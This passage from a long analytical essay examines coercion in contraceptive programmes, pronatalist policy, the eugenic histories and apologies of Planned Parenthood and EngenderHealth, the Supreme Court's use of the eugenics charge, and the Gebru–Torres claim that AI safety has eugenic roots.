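The disadvantage of an implant is that a woman needs a health worker to remove it, whereas she can stop taking pills without asking anyone. Senderowicz and Kolenda (2022) point out that staff can therefore coerce her long after the day they insert it. Jessica had headaches and asked to have her implant removed, but the health worker refused because two months of the five years remained. Another woman in the 2019 study described a neighbour whose baby died less than two months after she got an implant. The clinic refused to remove it, though staff had told her she could have it out whenever she liked.

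Researchers have found the same problem elsewhere. Nearly a third of implant users in a 2022 study in Senegal could not get a provider to remove the implant on their first attempt, according to *'When they force a woman, it's to save her life'*. Senderowicz and Nandagiri also cite studies of removal in Ghana and western Kenya.

Some of these clinics may have lacked trained staff or equipment. *[Un]met Need and [Un]wanted Family Planning*, a survey of women in Argentina, Ghana and India, mentions both inadequate resources and coercion as possible reasons for refusals. The two can be connected, because a manager who needs more users has more reason to spend money on inserting implants than on removing them, since each removal lowers the total. In 2013 FP2020 considered an indicator for the share of clinics equipped to remove implants and IUDs easily, but did not include it in the 15 core indicators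 it adopted that year.

### How common is the pressure?

The best recent figures come from the United States. *Patient Preferences or Provider Pressure?* (2025) reports that 18.5 percent of respondents had experienced coercion the last time they discussed contraception with a health worker. That includes 15.3 percent who were pressured to use it and 4.3 percent who were pressured not to. *Healthcare Provider-Based Contraceptive Coercion*, which seems to use the same group of 1,197 people, found that 42 percent had experienced coercion at some point in their lives. The researchers deliberately included extra members of minority groups, so these figures are not exact national estimates.

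The American results complicate the case against numerical goals. Doctors in the United States have no national target for the number of contraceptive users, yet many of their patients feel pressured. *Patient Preferences or Provider Pressure?* suggests that one reason is that public health programmes there have strongly favoured IUDs and implants because they are the most effective methods. A doctor who is sure that one method is best can be overbearing without a quota, though a quota adds a further reason to pressure patients.

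Surveys in poorer countries have asked different questions, so their results are hard to compare. In Nigeria, a 2024 study followed 1,020 married women aged 15 to 19 who were starting a modern contraceptive method. Among those who had begun within the past three months, 5 percent said they did not want to use contraception, according to *The State of Person-Centered Measurement for Family Planning Need and Use*. In Sri Lanka, researchers followed up women who had given birth in hospitals with and without a programme offering IUDs after delivery. *Assessing the association between a postpartum intrauterine device intervention and perceived pressure* reports that women with less education or more children were more likely to be using contraception and to have felt pressured.

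*[Un]met Need and [Un]wanted Family Planning* reports that, among Indian women surveyed, those using IUDs and other reversible long-acting methods were more likely than sterilized women to say they did not want to be using contraception. This is surprising given India's history of coercive sterilization. Other research has found that many sterilized Indian women regret the operation or did not know it was permanent. Some may have wanted to stop having children but had too little information about the operation.

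Women can also be pressured for reasons other than family size. In interviews with young Tanzanian women living with HIV, *She cannot use these methods before she has at least one child* found that most had been treated well when they got advice from a clinic they trusted. But one woman said staff kept her clinic card until she had an examination, and then inserted an IUD she did not want. Nothing in the interviews connects this with a contraceptive target.

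### Two clinics with the same use rate

Two hypothetical clinics each serve 1,000 women, of whom 400 use modern contraception. At the first clinic, all 400 chose it freely. At the second, nurses pressed 60 users into accepting a method and refused to remove the implants of another 40. In each clinic's area, 40 women want contraception but cannot get it.

| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
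| Users who chose freely | 400 | 300 |
| Users who accepted under pressure | 0 | 60 |
| Users who cannot get an implant removed | 0 | 40 |
| Non-users who do not want a method | 560 | 560 |
| Non-users who cannot get the method they want | 40 | 40 |
| **Use rate** | **40%** | **40%** |
| **Women whose situation is their own choice** | **96%** | **86%** |

The two clinics have the same use rate, and at each one 40 women want contraception and cannot get it. A donor who looked only at either figure would rate the clinics equally. The last row distinguishes them because it counts a woman who freely declines contraception as a success and a woman who uses it against her will as a failure.

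The two measures also create different incentives. If the second clinic removes the 40 implants as the patients asked, its use rate falls from 40 to 36 percent, while the share of women whose situation is their own choice rises from 86 to 90 percent. A manager judged by the use rate would be worse off for allowing the removals.

The last row is a simplified version of contraceptive autonomy, which *Rethinking family planning success metrics* defines as a free, full and informed choice. The choice is free if nobody pressures the woman and she can stop or change methods, full if she has access to the widest possible range of safe methods, and informed if she knows their benefits, side effects and risks. In a 2023 study, Senderowicz tested survey questions on all three conditions with 3,929 women in Burkina Faso. She found low levels of autonomy when she counted a woman as autonomous only if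 her choice met all three.

That requirement is so strict that a woman who is happy with her injections would fail it if nobody had told her about IUDs. That is a fault in her care, but few people would call it coercion. A ministry should therefore report the three parts separately, so that it knows whether to buy more kinds of contraceptive or discipline staff who threaten patients.

Asking women how they feel about their care would also miss some of the worst cases. Nancy's sister-in-law could not have complained about an implant she did not know she had. Another woman in the 2019 study, Laura, was in pain and asked to have her implant removed. The staff refused, and she told the interviewer she was glad, because health workers "know better than we do". Asking whether anyone had refused a woman's request would work better than asking whether she was satisfied.

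FP2020 admitted in its first report that routine data "arguably do not adequately measure" informed choice and autonomy. It planned to ask women whether anyone had told them about other methods, side effects, and what to do if they had any, but only in ten countries and in others that happened to be holding a large survey. Its question about who made the decision counted "jointly with provider" as a good result, which could easily include a nurse talking a reluctant patient into an implant. *When choice is not performative*, a study of clinics in Senegal, makes the related point that a woman may receive all the right information and still be unable to act on what she wants.

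### Fish and family planning on Lake Victoria

Some programmes are meant to bring benefits well beyond the patient. From 2011 to 2017, the American charity Pathfinder International led the Health of People and Environment in the Lake Victoria Basin project on the lake's Ugandan and Kenyan shores. USAID, the MacArthur and Packard foundations and other donors funded it. Staff worked with local groups to manage the fisheries and offered the same communities contraception and other reproductive health services.

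According to a project brief quoted by Senderowicz and Nandagiri, harmful fishing and farming practices and demand from a fast-growing population had overwhelmed the fisheries. People around the lake needed health care as well as fish, so the organizers thought it made sense to provide both through one project. They said this improved health and the management of natural resources more than separate programmes did.

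Senderowicz and Nandagiri consider the project population control in feminist language. They write that the project ignored pollution from fertilizer, mining, industry and fuel spills, as well as the spread of water hyacinth, an invasive plant that makes fishing harder. They argue that by offering contraception as a remedy for a shortage of fish, the organizers implicitly blamed poor black women for damage that businesses had caused.

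The project's critics are right that lowering birth rates was a poor way to solve the fishery's immediate problems. A child born in 2012 would have eaten very little fish by the time the project ended in 2017, while polluted water and overfishing were doing damage throughout. But their account leaves out some of the project's strengths. The brief lists fishing and farming practices as causes alongside population growth, and half of the work was managing the catch. The critics also give no evidence that anyone at the lake set contraceptive quotas or pressed women to accept a method. The women there may well have wanted the clinics, regardless of what the donors hoped the clinics would do for the fishery.

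### Can a programme serve both aims?

Karen Hardee and Win Brown, two of the most active defenders of combining rights with population aims, also worked on the safeguards for FP2020. *Voluntary, human rights-based family planning* (Hardee, Kumar and colleagues, 2014) proposed a way of reaching the goal that built human rights principles into the ordinary standards for programmes and quality of care. Senderowicz and Nandagiri object that the proposal lists lower fertility as one of its main outcomes, because they think rights should not need that justification.

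The two sides also define coercion differently. In *Achieving the goal of the London Summit on family planning* (2014), Hardee and others limit it to force, violence, intimidation or manipulation, and worry that a broader definition "could incriminate all family planning programs". Senderowicz includes anything that keeps a woman from choosing freely, even if nobody intends it. The narrower definition is better for deciding whom to blame, since it distinguishes a nurse who has only three methods to offer from one who threatens a patient. But it would still cover what happened to Cindy, Elizabeth and Jessica, so their cases count as coercion under either definition.

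Brown and Hardee quote a 2014 appeal in which Newman and colleagues argued that people can care about population and human rights at the same time. Newman and colleagues warned, much as Marge Berer had before Cairo, that supporters of reproductive rights who stay out of the discussion leave it to others. Brown and Hardee add that the loudest critics tend to come from rich countries, while African officials have their own reasons for concern. At the UN climate conference in 2021, Malawi's forestry minister said that gender and population growth should be at the centre of climate policy. This is a fair reminder that governments in poorer countries do not merely follow donors, but some of the strongest opponents of population policy at the time of Cairo, such as Farida Akhter of Bangladesh, also came from poorer countries.

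Brown and Hardee cite a study of population policies in sub-Saharan Africa as evidence that the Cairo conference changed policy. Policies written after the conference used the word "rights" 8.8 times on average, compared with 6.4 times in those written before it. The difference is statistically significant, but we can learn little about what nurses do from counting words in a national policy.

The defenders are right that one programme can serve both aims when a woman wants contraception, so the safeguards should be judged by how well they protect women who want another child or dislike every method on offer. FP2020's working group on rights operated only from 2013 to 2015. In the country Senderowicz studied, health centres still had quotas in 2017. She recommends giving staff as much credit for advising a woman who declines contraception as for advising one who accepts it. This would cost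 very little, and a government could adopt it while still aiming to lower birth rates.

### Policies to raise births

Senderowicz and Nandagiri call government efforts to raise birth rates and efforts to lower them "two sides of the same coin". They argue that in both cases, officials decide that women are having too many or too few children for the good of the economy or the nation, and set out to change that. Communist Romania, which restricted contraception and abortion, is the best-known example of a government that used force to raise birth rates.

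China has moved from limiting births to encouraging them. In July 2025, almost ten years after announcing the end of the one-child policy, its government introduced a subsidy of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. In January 2026 it ended a long-standing tax exemption for contraceptives.

These measures have a similar motive to the one-child policy, but they treat women differently. A woman can ignore the subsidy, whereas nobody could safely ignore a Chinese birth quota in 1983. The subsidy also helps parents who would have had the child anyway. The tax is closer to the older methods because it makes avoiding pregnancy more expensive, which matters most to people with little money.

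Brown and Hardee share some of this concern, warning that governments worried about low birth rates may cut back reproductive health services and restrict rights. A measure of contraceptive autonomy could also detect this kind of pressure, because it treats a woman like Sarah, whom a clinic turns away for having too few children, as lacking autonomy just as much as a woman who cannot get her implant removed.

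## Whether new names and apologies removed the charge of eugenics

Many organizations that once promoted population control still exist under other names, but the new names are poor evidence of whether the organizations changed. Critics often treat them as a disguise, while the organizations present them as a sign of real change. One group, for example, forced out its eugenicist founder and two years later chose a name that sounded more eugenic than the old one.

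### Old organizations, new names

On 29 January 1942 the Birth Control Federation of America became the Planned Parenthood Federation of America. According to NYU's *Birth Control Organizations*, a history from the project that edits Margaret Sanger's papers, the federation's leaders were mostly businessmen and male doctors. They wanted to talk about spacing births instead of limiting them, and they added marriage counselling and infertility services. Sanger objected because to her "birth control" meant women's power over their own lives, but she agreed to be honorary president. The change moved the organization away from feminism, and women's reproductive rights did not become its main cause again until the mid-1960s. The project's account of the change does not mention eugenics.

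The United Nations Fund for Population Activities became the United Nations Population Fund in 1987 and kept the initials UNFPA. Its purpose changed more in 1994, when governments adopted the Cairo programme, than it had with the new name. The Population Crisis Committee renamed itself Population Action International (now PAI) shortly before Cairo. At about the same time, it declined to sign a declaration by women's groups that called for an end to incentives.

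Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues founded Zero Population Growth in 1968. The group is now called Population Connection, a name that no longer states a goal, but it has not disowned Ehrlich. When he died in March 2026, *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* (Nater, 2026) credited him with a major role in launching "the population movement".

### From the Sterilization League to EngenderHealth

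The Sterilization League of New Jersey changed the most. Marian Olden founded it in January 1937, after failing to get a sterilization bill through the state legislature. EngenderHealth's *History* lists the people she thought unfit to be parents, including those with intellectual disabilities, psychiatric illness, criminal records or congenital blindness. The League never got a sterilization law passed. The table combines SNAC's guide to the group's archive, *Association for Voluntary Sterilization*, with the historian Ian Dowbiggin's *Reproductive Imperialism*, which draws on the same records.

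| Name | Leaders | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilization League of New Jersey, 1937–43 | Marian Olden | Small membership | Campaigning for compulsory sterilization |
| Birthright, 1943–50 | Olden until 1948; H. Curtis Wood from 1945 | Small membership | Promoting sterilization across the country |
| Human Betterment Association, 1950–64 | Wood until 1961 | Small membership; Hugh Moore from 1964 | Research, and referring patients to willing doctors |
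| Association for Voluntary Sterilization, 1965–84 | John Rague, later Ira Lubell | Moore; USAID from 1972 | Publicity, lawsuits, then training abroad |
| AVSC, then EngenderHealth, since 1984 | Several | USAID and other donors | Sterilization, later wider reproductive health care |

The sharpest break came in 1948, when board members who opposed compulsory sterilization removed Olden. They kept the name Birthright for two more years and then chose "Human Betterment", which a Californian eugenic foundation had already used. In the 1950s the association still listed "eugenic" questions among its research subjects.

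Money changed the association's work more than its new names did. Hugh Moore, who had made a fortune from paper cups, began supporting it in 1964, and it increasingly shifted its work from poor areas of the United States, such as Appalachia, to poor countries. USAID's first grant, in 1972, sped up this shift. In 2002 the association, by then called EngenderHealth, won the UN Population Award, which had gone to Indira Gandhi and China's Qian Xinzhong in its first year.

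Sterilization was called voluntary, but not every patient had freely chosen it. In 1971 the association and its allies persuaded the federal government to pay for sterilizing poor Americans. Over the next two years the association joined Zero Population Growth and the American Civil Liberties Union in suing hospitals that refused to sterilize patients who asked. Many women wanted the operation and could not get it, but other doctors were sterilizing poor women without proper consent. The government did not issue strong consent rules until 1978.

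In an apology in December 2021, EngenderHealth's leader admitted that the group's lawsuits had widened access to sterilization, but that without safeguards this access also led to coercive sterilizations of poor women and women of colour. The apology goes further than most such apologies because it covers the years after the group had rejected compulsion. It is vaguer about programmes abroad. The leader wrote that such abuses had also happened in other countries, some of them recently, but did not say whether any took place in the group's own programmes. The staff who did the research acknowledged that they were not historians.

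Dowbiggin doubts EngenderHealth's account of itself. He calls the spread of sterilization "one of the biggest imperialist ventures in all of history", and says that the main impetus for it in India came from the United States and other rich countries. This understates the responsibility of Indian officials, who set the quotas and some of whom had wanted family planning before independence. But his charge of imperialism would stand even if nobody at EngenderHealth had cared about heredity after 1948, because an organization can stop judging people's genes and still decide, from New York, that the poor should have fewer children.

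### Planned Parenthood and its founder

Planned Parenthood defended Sanger for decades. On 21 July 2020, Planned Parenthood of Greater New York (2020) announced that it would take her name off its Manhattan clinic because of her "harmful connections to the eugenics movement". It also wanted the city to rename Margaret Sanger Square. At the time, the affiliate also faced complaints from staff of colour about disrespect and missed promotions, and it dismissed its chief executive amid accusations of racism. In Gotham Gazette, the affiliate argued that it had to face all of Sanger's legacy so that patients could get care "free of fear, stigma, or shame".

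The national federation followed in April 2021. Alexis McGill Johnson, its president, wrote in the New York Times that Planned Parenthood was done making excuses for its founder. Her main reasons were that Sanger had spoken to the women's auxiliary of the Ku Klux Klan and had endorsed *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 ruling that allowed forced sterilization. Sanger had also backed the first trials of the contraceptive pill in Puerto Rico, where researchers gave the drug to as many as 1,500 women without telling them it was experimental. McGill Johnson did not say whether Sanger was a racist, and thought she could condemn what Sanger did without knowing.

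McGill Johnson was too kind when she wrote that Sanger eventually distanced herself from the eugenics movement because of its turn to explicit racism. Sanger stayed with the eugenicists through the 1930s and was still calling for the sterilization of "dysgenic" people in 1950.

Some historians think Sanger's critics go too far. The Nation's *Canceling Margaret Sanger Only Helps Abortion Opponents* cites her biographer Ellen Chesler, who said Sanger was a progressive who believed in racial integration. The black leaders W. E. B. Du Bois and Mary McLeod Bethune served on the board of Sanger's "Negro Project", which opened clinics in Harlem and the South, and Martin Luther King accepted an award in her name in 1966. Chesler also said that people associate *Buck v. Bell* more with Sanger than with the judges who decided it.

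The legal historian Paul Lombardo (2023), in *A Vigorous Campaign against Abortion*, objects to calling Margaret Sanger a leader of eugenics. Charles Davenport, the most prominent American eugenicist, thought she was a radical and did not want to be linked with her. In 1928 the eugenicist Paul Popenoe described her league as a "lunatic fringe".

This is a good answer to the claim that Sanger wanted to wipe out black Americans. Her opponents rely heavily on a letter in which she mentioned the idea that her project meant to "exterminate the Negro population", but she was explaining why black ministers should help to correct that idea if it spread. The defence does not clear her of eugenics, however, as the Nation column concedes. Its statement that she "did not oppose forced sterilization" is too mild for someone who had endorsed *Buck v. Bell*. The American Eugenics Society also endorsed her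 campaign five years after Popenoe wrote his insult.

The apology did not satisfy Planned Parenthood's opponents. Within days, anti-abortion campaigners told Catholic News Agency (2021) that the organization was still part of the problem. That June, in *Planned Parenthood Is The Greatest Threat To Black Lives In America* (2021), the Republican congressman Burgess Owens used McGill Johnson's words against her. The Nation column had warned that opponents would benefit most. They did gain a useful quotation, but they had been making the charge for decades. Their objection is to abortion, and no statement about Sanger could have met it.

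### The charge in the Supreme Court

Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilization law in 1907. Its legislators formally expressed regret in 2007, and in 2016 they banned abortions sought solely because of the fetus's race, sex or disability. Planned Parenthood sued. In *Box v. Planned Parenthood of Indiana and Kentucky* (2019), the Supreme Court declined to rule on the ban, but Justice Clarence Thomas defended it in a separate opinion as a way to prevent "modern-day eugenics".

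Thomas quoted Sanger calling abortion a horror and a disgrace to civilization, but he argued that her eugenic case for birth control applies even more strongly to abortion, because contraception only makes a birth less likely, while abortion after a prenatal test can prevent the birth of a particular child. He cited eugenicists who had wanted abortion legalized for that reason, and Alan Guttmacher, later Planned Parenthood's president, who in 1959 defended aborting fetuses likely to be "abnormal or malformed". By the figures he cited, about two-thirds of American women who learn that a fetus has Down syndrome end the pregnancy, and close to 100 percent do in Iceland.

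The American Eugenics Society changed the title of its journal from *Eugenics Quarterly* to *Social Biology*. The editor explained that birth control and abortion were turning out to be "great eugenic advances of our time", and that people would have resisted them if anyone had promoted them for eugenic reasons. This plain admission resembles the "crypto-eugenics" that C. P. Blacker had recommended in Britain. It shows what some eugenicists hoped to gain from legal abortion, though most people who campaigned for it had other reasons.

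Thomas relied on two historians who reject his conclusions. Adam Cohen, in *Clarence Thomas Knows Nothing of My Work*, objected to Thomas's use of his book on *Buck v. Bell*. He told Democracy Now! that the eugenics movement "was never about abortion", which was illegal at the time and opposed by the movement's leaders. Lombardo, whose book on the same case Thomas also cited, checked the writings of five American eugenics leaders. Davenport wrote in 1911 that no eugenicist could support destroying the unfit before or after birth. Harry Laughlin, who drafted the model sterilization law, wanted "a vigorous campaign against abortion" in 1939 and praised the Nazis for closing doctors' offices that performed it.

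National Review, a conservative magazine, replied that Thomas had written only that "some eugenicists" wanted legal abortion, which could be true even if most opposed it. But Thomas also wrote "many" elsewhere in the same opinion. His best evidence from before 1945 is that in 1934 the Eugenics Society in London advocated legal abortion for people it thought suitable for sterilization. Lombardo is right about the American leaders he studied, and Thomas named no American leader of that period who disagreed with them. But Lombardo's survey stops at the end of the Second World War, so it does not address the evidence about Guttmacher, who also sat on the board of the sterilization association.

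Even an accurate history would not settle whether abortion after a prenatal test is eugenics. Cohen says it is not, because eugenics means a government deciding who may reproduce, but that definition is too narrow. Frederick Osborn's reform eugenics relied on private choices, and it was still eugenics because he wanted those choices to improve the population. A woman who ends a pregnancy after a diagnosis is usually thinking about her own family and the life her child would have. A health service that set out to reduce the number of people with Down syndrome would be much closer to what Thomas fears.

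Thomas also pointed out that black women had nearly 3.5 times as many abortions per live birth as white women. Such a difference does not show that anyone intended it, as he himself argued in a footnote on racial discrimination.

Other judges have since taken up the charge. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Justice Samuel Alito cited Thomas's opinion in a footnote. The next year a federal judge in Texas, Matthew Kacsmaryk, cited it in a case against the abortion drug mifepristone. Kacsmaryk also wanted to revive the Comstock Act, one of the laws Sanger had fled in 1914. Lombardo points out that its author, Anthony Comstock, publicly supported eugenic sterilization.

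### Is the stigma uneven?

Paul Ehrlich never apologized for *The Population Bomb*, and his reputation suffered much less than Sanger's. In 2015 he said his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". Scott Alexander based an argument on this kind of contrast in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* (2023).

One character, Adraste, says that eugenics should stay taboo because even Francis Galton's milder version led to forced sterilization. Alexander responds that Galton's ideas led to several hundred thousand forced sterilizations without his consent, while Ehrlich's led to several million in India with his "full support". Yet University College London took Galton's name off a building in 2020, while Ehrlich received major scientific prizes. Alexander concludes that people don't really object to coercive sterilization unless it is done in the name of eugenics. A second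 character, Beroe, argues that if we can condemn forced sterilization and keep environmentalism, we can also condemn it and keep voluntary eugenics, such as a sperm bank for talented donors.

Alexander is right that Ehrlich supported coercion and won major prizes, including a MacArthur Foundation fellowship. The account of India is much less reliable:

- Alexander says that an economic crisis led to the Emergency. Indira Gandhi declared it after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice.
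- He counts President Johnson among Ehrlich's supporters and says Johnson made aid conditional on sterilizations. Johnson did press India about population, but he was doing so before Ehrlich's book came out in 1968, when donors favoured the IUD.
- He says the World Bank demanded more sterilizations in return for help in 1975. Its president praised the campaign during a visit in 1976, which is bad enough, but praise is not a loan condition.
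- He says the Ford and Rockefeller foundations provided much of the funding. Ford had paid for consultants and helped build the programme, but India's own government ran the drive and set its targets.
- His total of eight million operations in two years is too low, because India recorded 8.3 million in the second year alone.

The claim that Ehrlich caused India's coercion is the weakest part of the argument. India had targets and payments before he wrote, and the plan to sterilize fathers of three came from an Indian minister. (Alexander's quotation from the book wrongly presents this plan as Ehrlich's.) Ehrlich deserves blame for endorsing coercion, but it is hard to find anything Indian officials did because of him.

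Beroe's claim that environmentalists forcibly sterilized ten times as many people as eugenicists did is also doubtful. The United States sterilized about 60,000 people under its eugenic laws and Nazi Germany about 400,000, so ten times as many would be 4.6 million. That is more than half of the sterilizations in India's worst year, and nobody knows how many of those were forced. The comparison also leaves out the roughly 300,000 disabled and mentally ill people whom the Nazis killed, a figure that Alexander himself gives.

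Alexander also wrote that "no one cares" what Ehrlich had endorsed. Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) mentions that he advocated population control, then turns to his awards. The geographer Danny Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, wrote that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth had influenced oppressive policies. On 3 December, Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences for calling him a "visionary" without discussing his support for coercive sterilization. Alexander was right that respectable institutions could still honour Ehrlich and pass over the worst of what he had written, but plenty of people did care what he had endorsed.

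Adraste offers the best objection in the dialogue, that environmentalism has many other achievements and eugenics many other failures. The objection is stronger when we consider what would remain of each movement without its worst idea. Environmentalists can still protect whales and rivers if they give up population control, but eugenicists cannot stop judging who should have children, because that is their whole project, even when they pursue it with sperm banks. The fair comparison for eugenics is population control, which did lose its good name.

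In an afterword, Alexander adds a harder argument through a third character, Coria, who says that Ehrlich sincerely expected a catastrophe and that, if he had been right, only mass sterilization could have prevented it. On this view he was "stupid but not evil". Alexander does not fully accept Coria's position but admits that it bothers him. Thailand is a good counterexample because its birth rate fell quickly in the 1970s once people could get contraceptives. Even someone who believed the forecast therefore had no good reason to think that only force would work.

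Alexander himself endorses a more modest view, that past atrocities should make us wary of similar actions but should rarely make opinions unspeakable, because a society that bans opinions loses the ability to correct itself. Brown and Hardee similarly complain that people in their own field can no longer bring up population growth without suspicion. The stigma has not silenced governments, since dozens of them still had policies to lower fertility two decades after Cairo. It probably affects researchers and aid agencies in rich countries more, because their standing depends on colleagues and donors.

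India's history gives Alexander's point some support, because the government had censored the newspapers by the time the sterilization drive reached its worst.

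## The charge that AI safety has eugenic roots

Since 2023, critics have accused AI safety of eugenics, though the field has nothing to do with birth rates. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially through systems that people can no longer control. Some people in the field fear that such a system could kill everyone. They work in charities, universities, governments and the companies that build the most powerful models.

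Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. They began organizing in Oxford in about 2011 and focused at first on global poverty. The movement later became one of the main sources of money and recruits for AI safety.

### What Gebru and Torres argue

In "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argue that companies' ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, comes from British and American eugenics. Gebru is known for her work on bias in AI, and Torres spent years in the movement they now criticize. According to DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, on its page about the paper, racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists are still widespread among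 people building AGI.

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public discussion published by Truthdig, Torres says they needed the acronym because the same people kept turning up in several of the ideologies. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, had ties to nearly all seven. The table draws on notes that Globaia, a science education group, made on the paper.

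| Ideology | Main idea | Evidence offered of a eugenic link |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human limits | Julian Huxley, who popularized the word, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan can grow without limit | Leading members ranked races by intelligence on a mailing list in 1996 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon overtake humans | Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among threats to humanity in 2002 |
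| Cosmism | Our successors should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, wanted it to be "transhuman" |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Members are preoccupied with IQ and cite Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence |
| Effective altruism | Calculation shows how to do the most good | One organization tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ |
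| Longtermism | The far future matters more than almost anything today | Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre" could be a "small misstep" for mankind |

Gebru and Torres connect these through two waves of eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that supporters of the first wave tried to change a population over many generations by influencing who had children. Supporters of the second, from the 1990s, hoped genetic engineering and other technologies could improve people within one generation. Transhumanism joins the two waves. Huxley hoped humanity would "transcend itself". Torres says some people asked why they should stop at humans if breeding or engineering could produce the best possible ones. An intelligent machine could then be the superior being that eugenicists had wanted to breed.

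Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody should try to build AGI. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers cannot properly test a system for safety unless it has a defined job, so Gebru and Torres want "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. They also object to companies that call themselves AI safety organizations while building unsafe products. In their view, the promise of paradise and the warning of extinction both make AGI seem more important than the people it already harms.

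The argument contains three claims. The first, that AI safety descends from eugenics, requires evidence that people, money or ideas passed from one to the other. The second, that people in the field hold eugenic ideas today, depends on what they say, believe and fund. The third, that the field is doing harm, requires identifiable victims and some reason to think that these ideas, rather than the ordinary pursuit of profit, led to the harm.

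### Descent from eugenicists

Some of the claimed historical links are real, and a good history of AI safety's early years would have to include transhumanism. Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, two years before he became president of the Eugenics Society. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and his later work did much to persuade people that AI could be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an active Extropian in the 1990s, founded the Singularity Institute, one of the first organizations to work on AI safety.

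But these ties are looser than those between eugenics and population control, which shared money and leaders such as Frederick Osborn. Huxley's presidency ended in 1962, 26 years before the first organized transhumanist group, the Extropy Institute, opened. They are linked by the word "transhumanism" and the ambition to improve human beings, but they had no officers or grants in common.

*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post by a supporter of effective altruism, traces that movement to the philosophers William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer, and says that none of them is a eugenicist. Torres would dispute this for Singer, who in the 1980s co-wrote a book defending infanticide for some disabled newborns. Disabled people have good reason to object to that book, but its argument was about the suffering of the child and the family, and Singer was not trying to improve the population's heredity.

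Many people who worry about AI have no connection with any of this. In May 2023 Gebru wrote that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes her reasons, which were that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. That is very little evidence, because Bengio could find Bostrom persuasive about machines without accepting anything else Bostrom believes.

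In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven ideologies as holding them all. Many effective altruists fear advanced AI without being transhumanists, and many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how researchers think about AGI, warns that AGI's critics, including Gebru and Torres, risk making their target seem more uniform than it is. Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone building AGI shares these views, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race to build it. To support that claim, they need to show that the race would be slower without the ideologies, which they cannot do by listing who knew whom.

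Brennan does find some use for the acronym. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future. An outsider could easily miss how much they agree on. James Hughes, who runs a technology ethics institute, and the researcher Eli Sennesh are more critical of the label, and discussed their objections on a podcast, Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). In an earlier essay they had called the theory a conspiracy theory and argued that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. They are right about the progressive wings, but "conspiracy" is unfair because Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in several of these movements openly.

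Even if AI safety's ideas could be traced fully to eugenics, that would not show whether AI is dangerous. *Against TESCREALISM* calls the argument from ancestry a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by where it came from, and asks whether we should also throw out John Rawls's political philosophy because he supported eugenics. Similarly, economists would have doubted Coale and Hoover's forecast for India even if no eugenicist had paid for demography. Whether people can keep control of powerful AI depends on how the systems behave and how well the safeguards work.

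A field's origins are still a good reason to look for old assumptions that nobody has re-examined, like the one about social success that Osborn kept in his reform eugenics. If AI safety has inherited anything similar, it is probably the habit of ranking people by intelligence.

### Eugenic ideas held now

This claim depends largely on how broadly we define eugenics. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", meaning that parents rather than the state would choose the improvements. But eugenics literally means "good birth", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) says seems a suitable goal for every prospective parent. The label does little to discredit anyone if it also applies to most parents. In the historical sense, supporting embryo selection to improve a population would count as eugenics, but building a machine would not, because it doesn't change anyone's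 heredity.

Some of the evidence does fit the historical meaning. In 2002 Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures" in a list of existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential. He meant the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. Huxley had raised the same worry in 1948. Bostrom thought other developments would make the problem irrelevant before it became serious. He also wrote one of the racist messages on the Extropian mailing list and apologized for it in January 2023.

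Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a scoring system called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". People with an average IQ of 100 lost points, and only those with an IQ above 120 gained them. People working on AI scored highest, and those working on poverty or climate change scored low. The system was crude and insulting, and it lends some support to the complaint about ranking people, but the Centre wasn't trying to influence who had children.

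Some people in these circles support genetic selection. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience, discusses choosing embryos for intelligence. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay on the rationalist website LessWrong, favours giving parents access to reproductive genetics but condemns the eugenics movement's forced sterilizations and its social pressure on private choices. Whether the technology can be separated from the ideology in this way would depend on how free parents were to refuse it, which was also the problem with "voluntary" sterilization.

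### The dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum

On 28 October 2023 a pseudonymous user of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, published a long post in favour of genetic enhancement. The user argued that IQ is mainly genetic, that genes explain differences in average IQ between nations, and that education does little to change real intelligence. The post's sources included Richard Lynn, who called himself a scientific racist, and *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal whose founders had links to the far right.

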